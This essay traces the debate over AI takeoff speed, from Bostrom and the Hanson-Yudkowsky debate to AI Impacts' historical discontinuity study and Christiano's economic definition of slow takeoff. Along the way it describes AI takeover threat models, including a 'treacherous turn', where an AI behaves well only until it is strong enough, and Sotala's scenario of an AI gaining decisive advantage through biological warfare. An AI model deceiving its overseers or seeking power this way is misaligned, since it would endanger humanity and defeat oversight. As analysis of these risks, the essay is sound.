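# How 2018 arguments for continuous AI takeoff came to imply many developers and early warning

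## The debate about takeoff before 2018

AI takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence with modest influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence. Researchers disagree about how long it will take, whether it will involve a sudden jump, and how many companies or governments will have comparable systems at the end. In February 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, each argued that progress towards very powerful AI would probably come without a sudden jump. Many readers went further than the two arguments and came to expect that many developers would be near the frontier, that the world would use weaker AI widely before dangerous AI existed, and that failures would appear early enough for people to act.

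Those three expectations are about who has AI and what people notice, and neither follows from a claim about the shape of progress. But people were already linking them to the speed of takeoff before 2018, and some of the objections to that link are just as old.

### Takeoff and its speeds

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. The worry that its successors might quickly surpass people goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whom Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* quotes. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a still better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". CeSIA's textbook chapter *1.6 Takeoff* begins by distinguishing how fast this happens from when it happens.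 Someone can expect AGI in fifty years and a takeoff lasting one week, or AGI very soon and a takeoff lasting thirty years.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Duration mattered to Bostrom because it limits how much warning people get and what they can do in response. A slow takeoff gives them time to watch, argue and adapt, while in a fast one they have only the preparations they have already made, and "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost" (quoted in a blogger's 2020 notes on the book, also titled *Superintelligence*).

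Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likelier than a slow one. The reasoning, as Katja Grace of AI Impacts summarised it in *Superintelligence 6*, her reading-group notes on the chapter, starts from a simple ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, first because it would attract more money and attention, and then because the AI would do most of the work on itself. He used "crossover" for the point where the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. If recalcitrance stays flat or falls while effort rises, growth keeps accelerating. Grace was not persuaded, because promising projects attract more effort all the time without any of them coming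 to rival the whole world as a source of their own improvements.

"Soft" and "hard" are older names for slow and fast takeoff. LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* defines a soft takeoff as lasting years or decades, while Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, so a five-year takeoff is soft by the wiki's definition and moderate by Bostrom's. It is also unclear when a takeoff starts and ends. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* calls the usual criteria for a takeoff having occurred "generally ambiguous". The 2018 arguments used other measures: Christiano used world output, and AI Impacts measured jumps by how many years of earlier progress they equaled.

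A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to take over the world if it chose to. An outcome is unipolar if one actor or AI system holds dominant power and multipolar if several hold comparable power. Bostrom connected these ideas to takeoff speed in the book's next chapter, which Grace summarised in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). A faster takeoff widens the gap between a project and its competitors, and a wide enough gap gives the project a decisive advantage. Bostrom also listed other influences, including how readily ideas spread, whether governments regulate or seize the winnings, and how easy it is to stay ahead once ahead.

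### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008

Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, had argued about much of this on a shared blog in late 2008, in posts that became the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for very rapid self-improvement. Yudkowsky held that an AI able to redesign its own mind would have an enormous advantage over everything else. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson restated the scenario as a cheap, unnoticed machine in a basement that takes over the world in perhaps a weekend. He thought economic history was strong evidence against it. Growth had undergone a sudden, lasting acceleration only three times in the last few million years, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The gains had spread more equally each time, and better ways of sharing innovations seemed to be the main cause. On 18 November 2008, Hanson wrote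 that he and Yudkowsky disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful "suddenly and without warning". Hanson put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

That scenario has three parts (one system, a jump, no warning), and any of them could happen without the others, but people tended to accept or reject them together. One reader of the book, writing on the economics site Econlib, sided with Hanson and expected any superintelligence to arrive in a "gradual and decentralized manner", but gave no separate argument for "decentralized".

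The debaters themselves were sometimes more careful to separate the speed of progress from the size of one project's lead. Two days before naming the disagreement, Hanson had listed fifteen factors that decide how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the rest. They include the number of competitors, how much information leaks between them, whether they share standards, and whether quality depends on a few crucial choices or on many small ones. The overall pace of progress is not on the list. Hanson credited the more even spread of farming and industry mainly to leakier information. Yudkowsky agreed with every item and said the post should have been titled "Local vs. Global Takeoff". His proposed additions included "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. This does involve speed, but the speed of feedback inside one project, which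 is narrower than fast progress in the world at large. Yudkowsky also kept the two questions separate in a later technical report, whose announcement, *New report*, has its own item on whether to expect a foom in one project or across the whole economy.

A comment thread that December linked the length of a takeoff to warning and to rivals. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of positions posted on 11 December, Yudkowsky wrote that the core argument would still hold if a foom took two years rather than one week. One commenter (almost certainly Hanson, since the reply is addressed to "Robin") observed that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. The reply was that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard-of. Another commenter added that the longer a foom takes, the greater the chance that another begins elsewhere.

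Another commenter doubted that there would be a year of warning. If progress accelerated, the AI would look like a toy for most of the two years and become dangerous only near the end. People would then have to recognise the danger and gather the political will to act while they still could. This seems the hardest objection for optimists to answer, because it applies even on their slower timetable.

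### Three reasons to prefer a slow takeoff

The fullest early statement of the link is *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2014), a short essay that the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, published on 12 August 2014. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observed that people had discussed at length which speed was more likely but had said much less about which was better. They measured takeoff from the first near-human-level AI to either AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas or a world where AI does almost all economically productive work. A fast takeoff would take months, weeks or days, and a slow one years or decades. They gave three reasons to think that a slow takeoff was more likely to end well.

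One argument for preferring a slow takeoff was that safety researchers would have a much better idea of the threat and could fit their work to it, which might make that work several times more valuable. Nobody in 2014 could say what form AGI would take, so work done then might turn out to be useless. The argument depends on early systems resembling later ones closely enough for lessons to carry over.

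Their second reason, which they thought was perhaps more crucial, was that concern would spread through society. They could easily imagine that, once the danger was plainly imminent, public support would match or exceed that for work on climate change, and people would do perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as before. They considered the objection that some research has to happen in sequence, so many researchers who start late cannot replace a few who start early. They judged that the amount of extra work would probably outweigh this, and that a slower takeoff would also leave more time for sequential work. Their estimates of public support and safety work are guesses, and the essay cites no past case of a society responding this way. It also assumes that people would see the issue as imminent, but a long takeoff only gives them time to see it and doesn't guarantee that they would.

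Cotton-Barratt and Ord's last reason was that a slow takeoff seemed more likely to produce a highly multipolar world. They thought commercial developers would probably license copies of their AGI for various applications, and competitors would have time to catch up with systems of their own. Only the second mechanism adds independent developers, since licensing could spread AI widely while leaving one company in control of the underlying system.

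A slower takeoff gives rivals more time to catch up. In Bostrom's historical examples, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of their followers. If the nearest rival is one year behind and takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes 51 weeks before the rival begins, whereas in a ten-year takeoff the two overlap for nine years. But Bostrom had noted that if growth accelerates, a project that starts just behind the leader may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

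Cotton-Barratt and Ord were not sure that a multipolar outcome would be good overall, but they saw some advantages. They thought it would probably keep the balance of power closer to the existing one in the short term, and would be less exposed to a single point of failure or to a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well only until it is strong enough not to need to.

They concluded that people should push for slow takeoffs where they can, but that safety research should concentrate on fast ones, because a fast takeoff would leave so little time for anyone else's work that each early contribution would count for more. The first piece of advice led them to suggest, oddly, that people should perhaps prefer AI modelled on the brain. Safety researchers held it against such AI that it would be hard to understand, but the same opacity might hinder it from improving itself quickly. Hanson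 later made a related point about where effort should go. *Foom justifies AI risk efforts now* argues that it is the prospect of a sudden local explosion that could make it sensible for people outside the AI projects to worry about control today.

All three of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's reasons depend on how long takeoff lasts, not on how smooth it is. Even a perfectly smooth takeoff that lasted a month would give researchers, voters and competitors only a month to respond.

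### Christiano's note and Sotala's objection

By October 2014, Christiano had joined the argument with a guest note in Grace's reading group. He wrote that new technologies do not usually let a small group take over the world, because the group still does research more slowly than everyone else combined and normally sells or leases the technology. For AI to be different, a technological lead would have to raise productivity enormously. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase to outcompete the rest of the world, equivalent to ten trillion dollars a year, or about an eighth of world output at the time. Christiano called such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

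A commenter replied that a project need not outproduce the world if it could overpower the armies or steal what others made. Christiano thought it more likely that others would confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force. He did allow that if AI research suddenly became the most valuable resource, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might hold 90% after the revaluation. But that too required a fast change that few people had anticipated. Without rapid changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. This reasoning is close to the later argument that continuous progress implies many developers, but it assumed that developers sell what they make, a premise that later versions sometimes dropped.

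In the same notes, Grace added her own caution that AI could be far more capable than the rest of humanity put together and still give nobody a decisive advantage, because different parties might control different copies.

In April 2016, Kaj Sotala, who had earlier summarized the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate, gave the opposite caution in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*. He argued that a hard takeoff is sufficient for quickly gaining a decisive strategic advantage but not necessary. Earlier writers had concentrated on hard takeoffs because an AI vastly better than people at everything would obviously win. But an AI needs only enough offensive ability in some area to overcome humanity's defences there. Sotala's example was an AI that excels at biological warfare but is merely competent at logistics and production. It devastates society with plagues, then rebuilds using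 drone factories it bought legally.

On this account, whether a small edge is enough depends on things that have little to do with takeoff speed. Attack may be easier than defence. Sotala cited the security writer Bruce Schneier's view that attackers are nimbler and benefit from new technology first. An AI whose only goal is to compute digits of pi can also use cruder methods than one whose goal is for living people to be happy, so it needs less ability to win. But an AI that still runs on electricity from human-operated power plants has to keep their operators alive, unless it expects them to destroy it first and decides to take the risk.

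Sotala set one AI against humanity and left out rival AIs of similar strength, which might help defend humanity. The scenario is therefore compatible with Cotton-Barratt and Ord's forecast of several competitors, but it gives reason to doubt that a slow takeoff would stop any one of them from winning outright. Vadim Kosoy, commenting under the post, pointed out that infrastructure will become more automated as progress continues, making it easier for an AI to survive without people. In that respect, a longer takeoff could help the attacking AI.

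## Discontinuity as AI Impacts measured it

Writers before 2018 argued mostly about how long takeoff would last. AI Impacts asked a narrower question that history could help answer, which was how often a single advance puts a technology far ahead of its past trend. The group had been collecting examples since 2015, and on 23 February 2018 it published its view of what they implied for AI in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. Its researchers concluded that no argument they had seen justified thinking a large jump in AI was more likely than the "extremely low base rate for all technologies" would suggest. They considered the question open because many people who had thought about it disagreed with them.

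### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts uses "discontinuity" to mean an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what its past trend would predict. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years that progress at the earlier rate would have taken to produce the same gain. AI Impacts gives an example from a chart of the best chess programs' ratings, where it identified 2007 as a discontinuity of a little over five years.

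For a trend that rises by a steady amount each year, the calculation in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* comes to:

size in years = (new record − old record) / past gain per year − years since the old record

Suppose the deepest hole anyone has drilled by 2000 is 1,000 metres, and the record has been rising by 20 metres a year. In 2004 a new drill reaches 1,600 metres. The extra 600 metres would have taken 30 years at the old rate but took four, so the discontinuity is 26 years. If the record had been rising by 200 metres a year, the same 600 metres would be three years' progress in four years, which is one year behind the old trend. For a trend that grows by a steady percentage, the same calculation uses logarithms. Because the formula subtracts the time that has passed, a technology that doesn't improve for a century and then catches up with its old trend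 all at once doesn't count as discontinuous.

The size of a jump in years depends on how fast the trend was already moving. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites an estimate that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. At that rate, ten years of progress is about a millionfold increase. A developer could use ten thousand times as much computing power as anyone before it and still be less than seven years ahead of the trend, short of the ten years AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity worth reporting. Even if ten-year discontinuities are very rare, AI could still make jumps that would astonish people outside the field.

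### What AI Impacts knew in 2018

In 2018 AI Impacts wrote, on limited evidence, that discontinuities of more than about ten years seemed rare. It had verified around five and knew of several other likely ones, but hadn't finished looking. A footnote lists the documented cases as nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and "somewhat faster aeroplanes".

The page also excludes several kinds of jump. Any measure that starts at zero makes an infinite jump when it first becomes positive, as the number of Xootr scooters in the world did on the day the company made its first one. AI Impacts set these cases aside to deal with separately. It also ignored contrived or needlessly specific measures, since miles per dollar on one brand of scooter will be jumpier than miles per dollar for transport as a whole. And it left out measures that nobody is trying to improve, such as the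 number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns, which could rise sharply if one rich person took an interest.

AI Impacts' exclusion of measures that start at zero is contentious. Someone who thinks AGI will be the first thing of its kind might argue that its most important abilities will also go from zero straight to a high level. AI Impacts replied that if a new ability mattered, some broader and older measure would jump along with it. For example, a trait that let AGI transform the economy would also affect how well people can turn resources into profit. That seems right for abilities with an economic use. AI Impacts said it would reconsider if someone found a counterexample.

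### The finished study

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported the results of a much larger search. AI Impacts had gathered around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have progressed discontinuously. Some came from questions on Facebook and Quora, and some from searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. Others came from a public bounty, which Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* put at $50 to $500 for a strong example. AI Impacts had not yet fully investigated about fifty of the suggestions when it described its methods.

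For the rest, the researchers chose measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which they could find data. They judged by eye whether the past trend was linear or exponential, and calculated how many years ahead of it each new record was. They called a discontinuity "moderate" if it was between ten and a hundred years ahead and "large" if it was a hundred or more. Some trends were so noisy or sparse that a new point could be centuries ahead of the best guess without being very surprising, so they used "robust" for cases they judged to be a clear break from a well-established trend.

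The project's main page, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in April 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas. (Grace's report says 37.)

| | More than 10 years | More than 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| All discontinuities | 88 | 39 |
| Robust discontinuities | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 |
| Trends with at least one robust one | 16 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

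One event can disrupt several trends, so the 88 discontinuities came from only 63 events. Ten of those events produced a robust discontinuity of more than a century. They include an Egyptian pyramid, two telegraph cables, a German gun that fired shells 25 miles into the air, and the atomic bomb.

The atomic bomb is the most famous discontinuity AI Impacts found. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to roughly twice as powerful. The "Fat Man" bomb of 1945 was around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts this jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and other ways of drawing the earlier trend still give more than 3,000.

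AI Impacts did not, however, find that nuclear weapons clearly improved explosive power per dollar, though it had too few earlier prices to establish a trend. In 2014 dollars, making one more early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or about $111,000 if the cost of the whole Manhattan Project is spread over the first nine bombs. TNT itself cost around $10,500 a ton in 1920, though this covers only the explosive and not the rest of a conventional bomb.

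The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. Ocean liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years when Alcock and Brown flew across in 1919 at around four times the liners' record speed. Grace attributed the jump to the range a plane needed to make the crossing. If the Wright brothers' 1903 plane could have crossed at its top speed of about 30 miles an hour, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But no plane could cross until its range reached about 1,600 miles, and by then planes had been getting faster for sixteen years, so the transatlantic record rose by all of that improvement at once.

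In a third case, the size of the discontinuity depended heavily on which curve the researchers fitted to past progress. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in the size of British warships. But warship size had grown more like a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Against that trend, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early, and the warship record itself no longer contains any discontinuities of more than ten years.

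Two of the trends were about AI, and AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years in either. The chess record is fairly good evidence, since it runs from 1984 to 2018. AI Impacts had only two earlier years of results to compare with those of AlexNet, the neural network that did strikingly well in a 2012 image-labelling contest.

### From other technologies to AI

In 2018, AI Impacts argued from history that large discontinuities are rare in technology generally, so someone who knows nothing special about AGI should think one unlikely there too. It added that anyone who expects one needs a reason to think AI is different, and that the reasons people had offered seemed weak.

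AI developers still use this reasoning. DeepMind's safety plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes "approximate continuity", and its first supporting claim is that large jumps are rare across technologies. But DeepMind means continuity relative to inputs such as computing power and research effort, not calendar time. If the inputs grew explosively, AI could improve explosively too without violating the assumption.

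The 2018 page covers eleven arguments that AI is different, with a reply to each and the evidence that would change the researchers' minds. Some of the arguments are weak. For instance, developers' ability to copy software cheaply could amplify a jump but could hardly cause one. Four of the others deserve a closer look.

The argument from hominid variation is that if evolution suddenly got much more out of intelligence somewhere near the human level, AI research might too. Humans are vastly more successful than other hominids in some ways, although little evolutionary time separates them. A proponent quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* compares general intelligence to "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added".

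Like Christiano, AI Impacts replied that evolution wasn't selecting for the things humans are so good at. It favoured short-term physical and social success, and it is unclear that humans were far ahead of earlier hominids at that. Engineers who aimed directly at human-like abilities would probably build something like a worse human first. AI Impacts also suggested that people owe their success more to language and learning from each other than to individual brilliance.

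That last point could also support a discontinuity. A commenter on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a 2021 discussion between Christiano, Yudkowsky and several others, observed that the world now holds more useful information about how to think than ever before, so a model that became just good enough to pick out the useful parts might improve very quickly. This is a plausible way for a threshold to arise, but the commenter offered no measurement suggesting that one exists.

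Good's **intelligence explosion** argument is that better AI makes it easier to build better AI. AI Impacts pointed out that this process wouldn't strictly be discontinuous, since each step would be only a little faster than the last, though it might feel like a discontinuity to people living through it. It also replied that feedback loops are common and very rarely go fast enough and far enough to dominate the world, so someone would have to show why this one was exceptional, perhaps with a quantitative model of the loop.

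The demand is fair, but the reply is just another base rate, while the argument was a specific claim about what happens when AI does the research that improves it. The *Great Eastern* also shows that measurements might not resolve the disagreement. Growth that keeps accelerating looks like a series of jumps to someone extrapolating an exponential, but not to someone who has guessed the right curve. Whether the growth counts as discontinuous hardly matters to a government deciding how long it has to respond.

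If intelligence rests on one simple algorithm, researchers might find it in one step or a few, and each step would bring a lot of progress. Evolution found intelligence fairly quickly, which is some reason to suspect it is simple. Some people also think a wide range of intellectual work requires little beyond the mental moves a good Go player makes.

AI Impacts answered that people have invented many simple things, yet discontinuities are rare. It would find the argument compelling if intelligence were unusually simple even among inventions, and if very simple inventions caused jumps more often than anyone had noticed. It also considered that deep learning may already be the simple idea. The remaining work would then mostly be adding hardware, which people would ordinarily expect to give continuous progress.

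This argument seems to have held up the worst. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* attributes many of the breakthroughs of the last ten to fifteen years to giving learning systems more computing power and data, with better algorithms making both go further. It also cites a 2024 study which found that average performance across many benchmarks is fairly predictable from computing power. If there was one key idea, researchers found it before 2018 and have been scaling it up since.

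Even if a technology improves smoothly, what people can do with it may change suddenly. Boats can get slightly better every year until one of them can reach the next island. AI Impacts argued that higher spending can offset such jumps in usefulness. Suppose guns are a hundred times more useful if their bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second, and the best gun manages 100. Manufacturers will spend more and more to reach 500, up to the point where the faster gun costs nearly a hundred times as much to make. When it arrives, bullet speed jumps, but value for money rises little or not at all. Progress should therefore be smoothest in whatever people care about most.

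AI Impacts called this a theoretical argument and didn't know how well supported it was. It offered nuclear weapons as some support, since they jumped in power per kilogram but not obviously in power per dollar. But the argument only works if people can see the threshold coming, and in this case they couldn't. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* says that even physicists did not generally think such weapons were possible a few years before the first ones, and its *What's up with nuclear weapons?* concludes that people discovered them only after they were already worth building. Nobody had spent decades competing to build them sooner by paying more. Early bombs cost about as much as TNT for the same explosion, but that looks more like luck than the result of competition.

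A better counter is that many technologies have payoff thresholds, so thresholds don't explain why AI in particular should jump. One variant of the argument tries to explain this by making human ability the threshold, so that a machine goes from being worth little to being worth a lot when it improves from slightly worse than a person to slightly better. AI Impacts replied that people's skills vary widely and that machines overtake people at different times on different tasks.

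### How good is the base rate?

Everything so far depends on large jumps being rare. AI Impacts meant its 2020 study to show how easy it is to find large discontinuities and where they tend to arise, not to establish how rare they are. It looked for technologies that had jumped, so its sample is heavily skewed towards them, and it calls the result a "loose upper bound" on how common large discontinuities are in similar trends.

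This upper bound isn't very low. About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust discontinuity. Grace wrote that discontinuities seemed more common than she had thought, though still not that common. AI Impacts nevertheless kept the phrase "extremely low base rate" when it updated its 2018 page six weeks later.

The same data give several base rates. The average trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump, but such jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend. For a technology that improves at a steady pace, it doesn't much matter which figure a forecaster uses. But if much of AI's development will happen within a few years, the yearly figure makes a jump look negligible, while the share of progress makes it look like a serious possibility. The share of progress seems more relevant to takeoff, because the question is how AI gets from one level of ability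 to another, however long that takes.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list because its editors hadn't chosen them with jumps in mind. He then judged whether each technology had seen a jump, mostly from its Wikipedia article. He thought 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the jumps seemed big, which is 24% of the technologies, and he guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' tests for a large, robust discontinuity.

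An AI Impacts researcher replied that even this might be too high, because many of the entries were whole fields. A field as broad as robotics contains so many technologies that one of them is likely to have jumped at some point, even if jumps are rare. A commenter on the *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* added that Sempere's figure covers the entire history of a technology, while the argument about AI is over a jump near the arrival of AGI. Both objections imply a lower figure, but Sempere himself gave a higher one for AI, about 30% for a large, robust discontinuity at some time, though he said he hadn't reached it in any principled way.

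Statistics from AI itself are scarcer. *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) models how records on machine-learning benchmarks improve, and suggests that at most one in fifty improvements exceeds an order of magnitude. Researchers set a great many records, so some jumps that large could still occur. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also calls sudden, broad improvements in algorithms rare but impossible to rule out, and describes the evidence as highly limited.

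The answer also depends on the choice of measure. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was a jump of more than 2,000 years of progress in the time needed to send a 140-character message. But the cable was so slow that a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend in product features, such as the size of a ship, and 0.3 per trend in measures closer to a product's purpose, none of them large. This fits the idea that progress is smoothest in what people care about most, though there were only six trends of the second kind.

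A sceptic could distrust the whole exercise because of the same flexibility. One commenter on Sempere's post complained that with enough hindsight and enough variables to choose from, someone can make almost anything look continuous, including the Industrial Revolution. The commenter thought it more useful to ask whether a change was sudden for the large groups that had to respond to it. Progress in shipbuilding may have been smooth in Europe, for example, but the change was still sudden for the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he had not looked for smooth measures, and had counted radar as a discontinuity even though it went through several gradually improving versions. Still, the commenter had a point about AI, because progress that looks smooth to the few researchers tracking it can take everyone else by surprise.

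In the 2021 conversation, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued that AI shouldn't be grouped with technologies like bridges and telegraphs. General intelligence has already taken over the world once, in the form of humans, and Bensinger thought that for anyone trying to build more of it, the record of other technologies "just goes out the window". He compared relying on that record to walking into a bookshop and worrying that it won't have books because most shops don't sell them. He also imagined aliens telling someone in 1800 that new physics would one day make city-destroying bombs possible. To work out whether such a bomb would also set fire to the atmosphere, that person would need physics, and the history of boat and building sizes would be almost no help.

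Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the history was still the right place to start. If one technology in twenty had made a jump of the relevant kind, he would start with a probability of about 5% and revise it as he learned more. He compared this to estimating whether a stranger called Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. She probably doesn't, because most people don't, but the odds rise if she runs a haunted house every Halloween. "Entirely new physics" would be similar evidence about a bomb. Shah knew of nothing comparable about AI, and asked why AGI shouldn't just be ordinary AI scaled up.

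Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy worried that if he put the chance of a jump in AI above 5% because the details seemed plausible, he would have to do the same for every start-up with a plausible plan to revolutionise its industry, though most such start-ups never do.

Shah seems to have the stronger argument, because Bensinger's depends on general intelligence being as different from existing AI as fission is from TNT, and developers have kept getting more capable systems by scaling up the kind they already had. But that evidence comes from AI itself, and the pyramids and bridges add very little to it. Someone who rejected Shah's view of machine learning would have no reason to treat those examples as decisive.

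### What the study did not measure

AI Impacts listed a decisive strategic advantage among the outcomes that a discontinuity would make more likely, but its historical data can't confirm this. The researchers recorded the best performance they could verify at each date. They didn't record how many people or countries could match it, or how long the others took to catch up.

AI Impacts' measure of discontinuity doesn't capture how much strategic advantage a technology gives the first country to have it. The United States tested its first nuclear bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, so one country had the weapon to itself for four years. Christiano, in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, suggested that a lead of that length amounted to a decisive strategic advantage, and that two years probably wouldn't have been enough. Several commenters disagreed, pointing out that the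 United States still had fewer than a hundred bombs in 1948 and that the slow planes carrying them might not have got past Soviet fighters. The 7,000-year jump in power per kilogram can't settle this disagreement, and neither can the cost per ton, which showed no discontinuity even though a single country owned every bomb.

The data also don't show who was using the earlier versions. Transatlantic flight and the atomic bomb both count as large, robust discontinuities, but passengers had been crossing the Atlantic on liners for decades before anyone flew across, while there were no weaker atomic bombs in the 1930s for people to get used to.

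The researchers also didn't track accidents. Grace mentions that a boiler exploded on the *Great Eastern*'s maiden voyage and killed six people, but only as an example of the ship's bad luck. The researchers didn't look at whether boilers had been exploding on smaller steamships, or whether the *Great Eastern*'s builders had taken any notice of it.

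## Slow takeoff as Christiano defined it

On 24 February 2018, the day after AI Impacts published its page, Christiano posted the essay *Takeoff Speeds* on his blog. He too expected no sudden jump, but he measured progress by its effect on the world economy rather than by the performance of individual machines. This let him make a claim about what AI would already be doing when the most powerful systems arrived. Fast economic growth would be only one of their consequences, but Christiano thought it was a good guide to the others, including large military advantages.

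### Four years before one

Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. If the one-year doubling comes without a four-year doubling before it, the takeoff is fast. He expected the same pattern on other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

For an economy that grows at a steady rate, the time it takes to double comes from:

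(1 + growth rate)^years = 2

World output grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. So in a slow takeoff, the economy grows at around six times its usual rate for a few years before it grows at more than thirty times that rate.

Suppose growth in successive years is 10%, 18%, 25%, 35%, 60% and then 100%. An economy that starts at 100 reaches 219 after four years, before it first doubles within a single year in year six, so the takeoff is slow. Now suppose growth is 3%, 3%, 5%, 20% and then 100%. Output rises by only 34% in the four years before the year in which it doubles, so the takeoff is fast. This is true even though the world would have had a year of 20% growth as a warning, far more than the world economy has ever grown in a year.

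Christiano's main criterion counts some abrupt accelerations as slow. If growth is 3% a year for three years, then 84%, then 100%, output about doubles over the first four years, before doubling again in the fifth. This meets the criterion, although growth jumped from 3% to 84% in a year and nearly all of the first doubling came in the fourth year. His version with eight and two years excludes this case, because the economy would have grown by only about a quarter in the eight years before its first two-year doubling.

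AI can also stay a tiny part of the economy until shortly before the end. In the table below, human output grows by 3% a year, while AI output starts at 1/81 of human output and triples every year.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 103 | 3.7 | 106.7 | 5% |
| 2 | 106.1 | 11.1 | 117.2 | 10% |
| 3 | 109.3 | 33.3 | 142.6 | 22% |
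| 4 | 112.6 | 100 | 212.6 | 49% |
| 5 | 115.9 | 300 | 415.9 | 96% |

Output more than doubles in the first four years, and the first one-year doubling begins about a month later. This is a slow takeoff, even though AI accounted for only about 1% of output at the start. It qualifies only narrowly, because if human output stayed constant, the total would rise by 98% in those four years and the takeoff would be fast. If AI output quadrupled each year, the total would rise by only about two-thirds before the first one-year doubling began. The case in the table does not meet the version of the definition that uses eight and two years, because output grows by only about 44% in the eight years before its first two-year doubling.

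When he wrote the essay, Christiano gave fast takeoff, as he defined it, about a 30% chance. He later raised this to 40–50%, but he put almost all of that probability on scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. The table also assumes AI simply adds its output to what people produce. Christiano expected people and AI to be more productive together than apart, which would make some of the growth happen earlier and a slow takeoff more likely.

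The name "slow takeoff" is confusing because it means that AI has larger effects sooner. Christiano headed one part of the essay "Slower takeoff means faster progress" for this reason. In the fast takeoff he was arguing against, growth might jump from 3% a year to 3,000% with no period of 30% growth in between, and the world would look fairly normal until someone built the AI that changed it. In a slow takeoff, earlier systems would have already radically changed the world by the time that AI arrived.

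"Sooner" here means sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence. Yudkowsky called the phrasing disingenuous in a September 2021 discussion of the essay with Christiano, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect AI's large effects to come later, counting from today. That complaint about the slogan is fair, but it doesn't affect the definition, which specifies no dates.

Nor was Christiano denying that there would be an intelligence explosion. He expected one. In the 2021 discussion he described AI that doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research, after which it might take six months to double it again, then three months, and so on. If the first doubling takes a year and each one takes half as long as the last, the total time is:

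12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

If the first doubling takes one year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, an unlimited number of doublings fits into two years without a jump. An economy whose doublings took 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years would show the same explosive growth and comfortably meet Christiano's criterion.

### Why weaker AI should matter first

Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. The slightly worse one would also transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. So the transformation will be well under way before the incredibly intelligent AI exists. Christiano imagined "merely very powerful" AI raising growth to perhaps 50% a year, and guessed that going from there to 100% would take years rather than months or decades.

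Hardly anyone disputes that a worse version of a powerful AI would come first. Christiano's argument also depends on the much less obvious claim that this version would have almost as much impact. He thought this claim had held up very well in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

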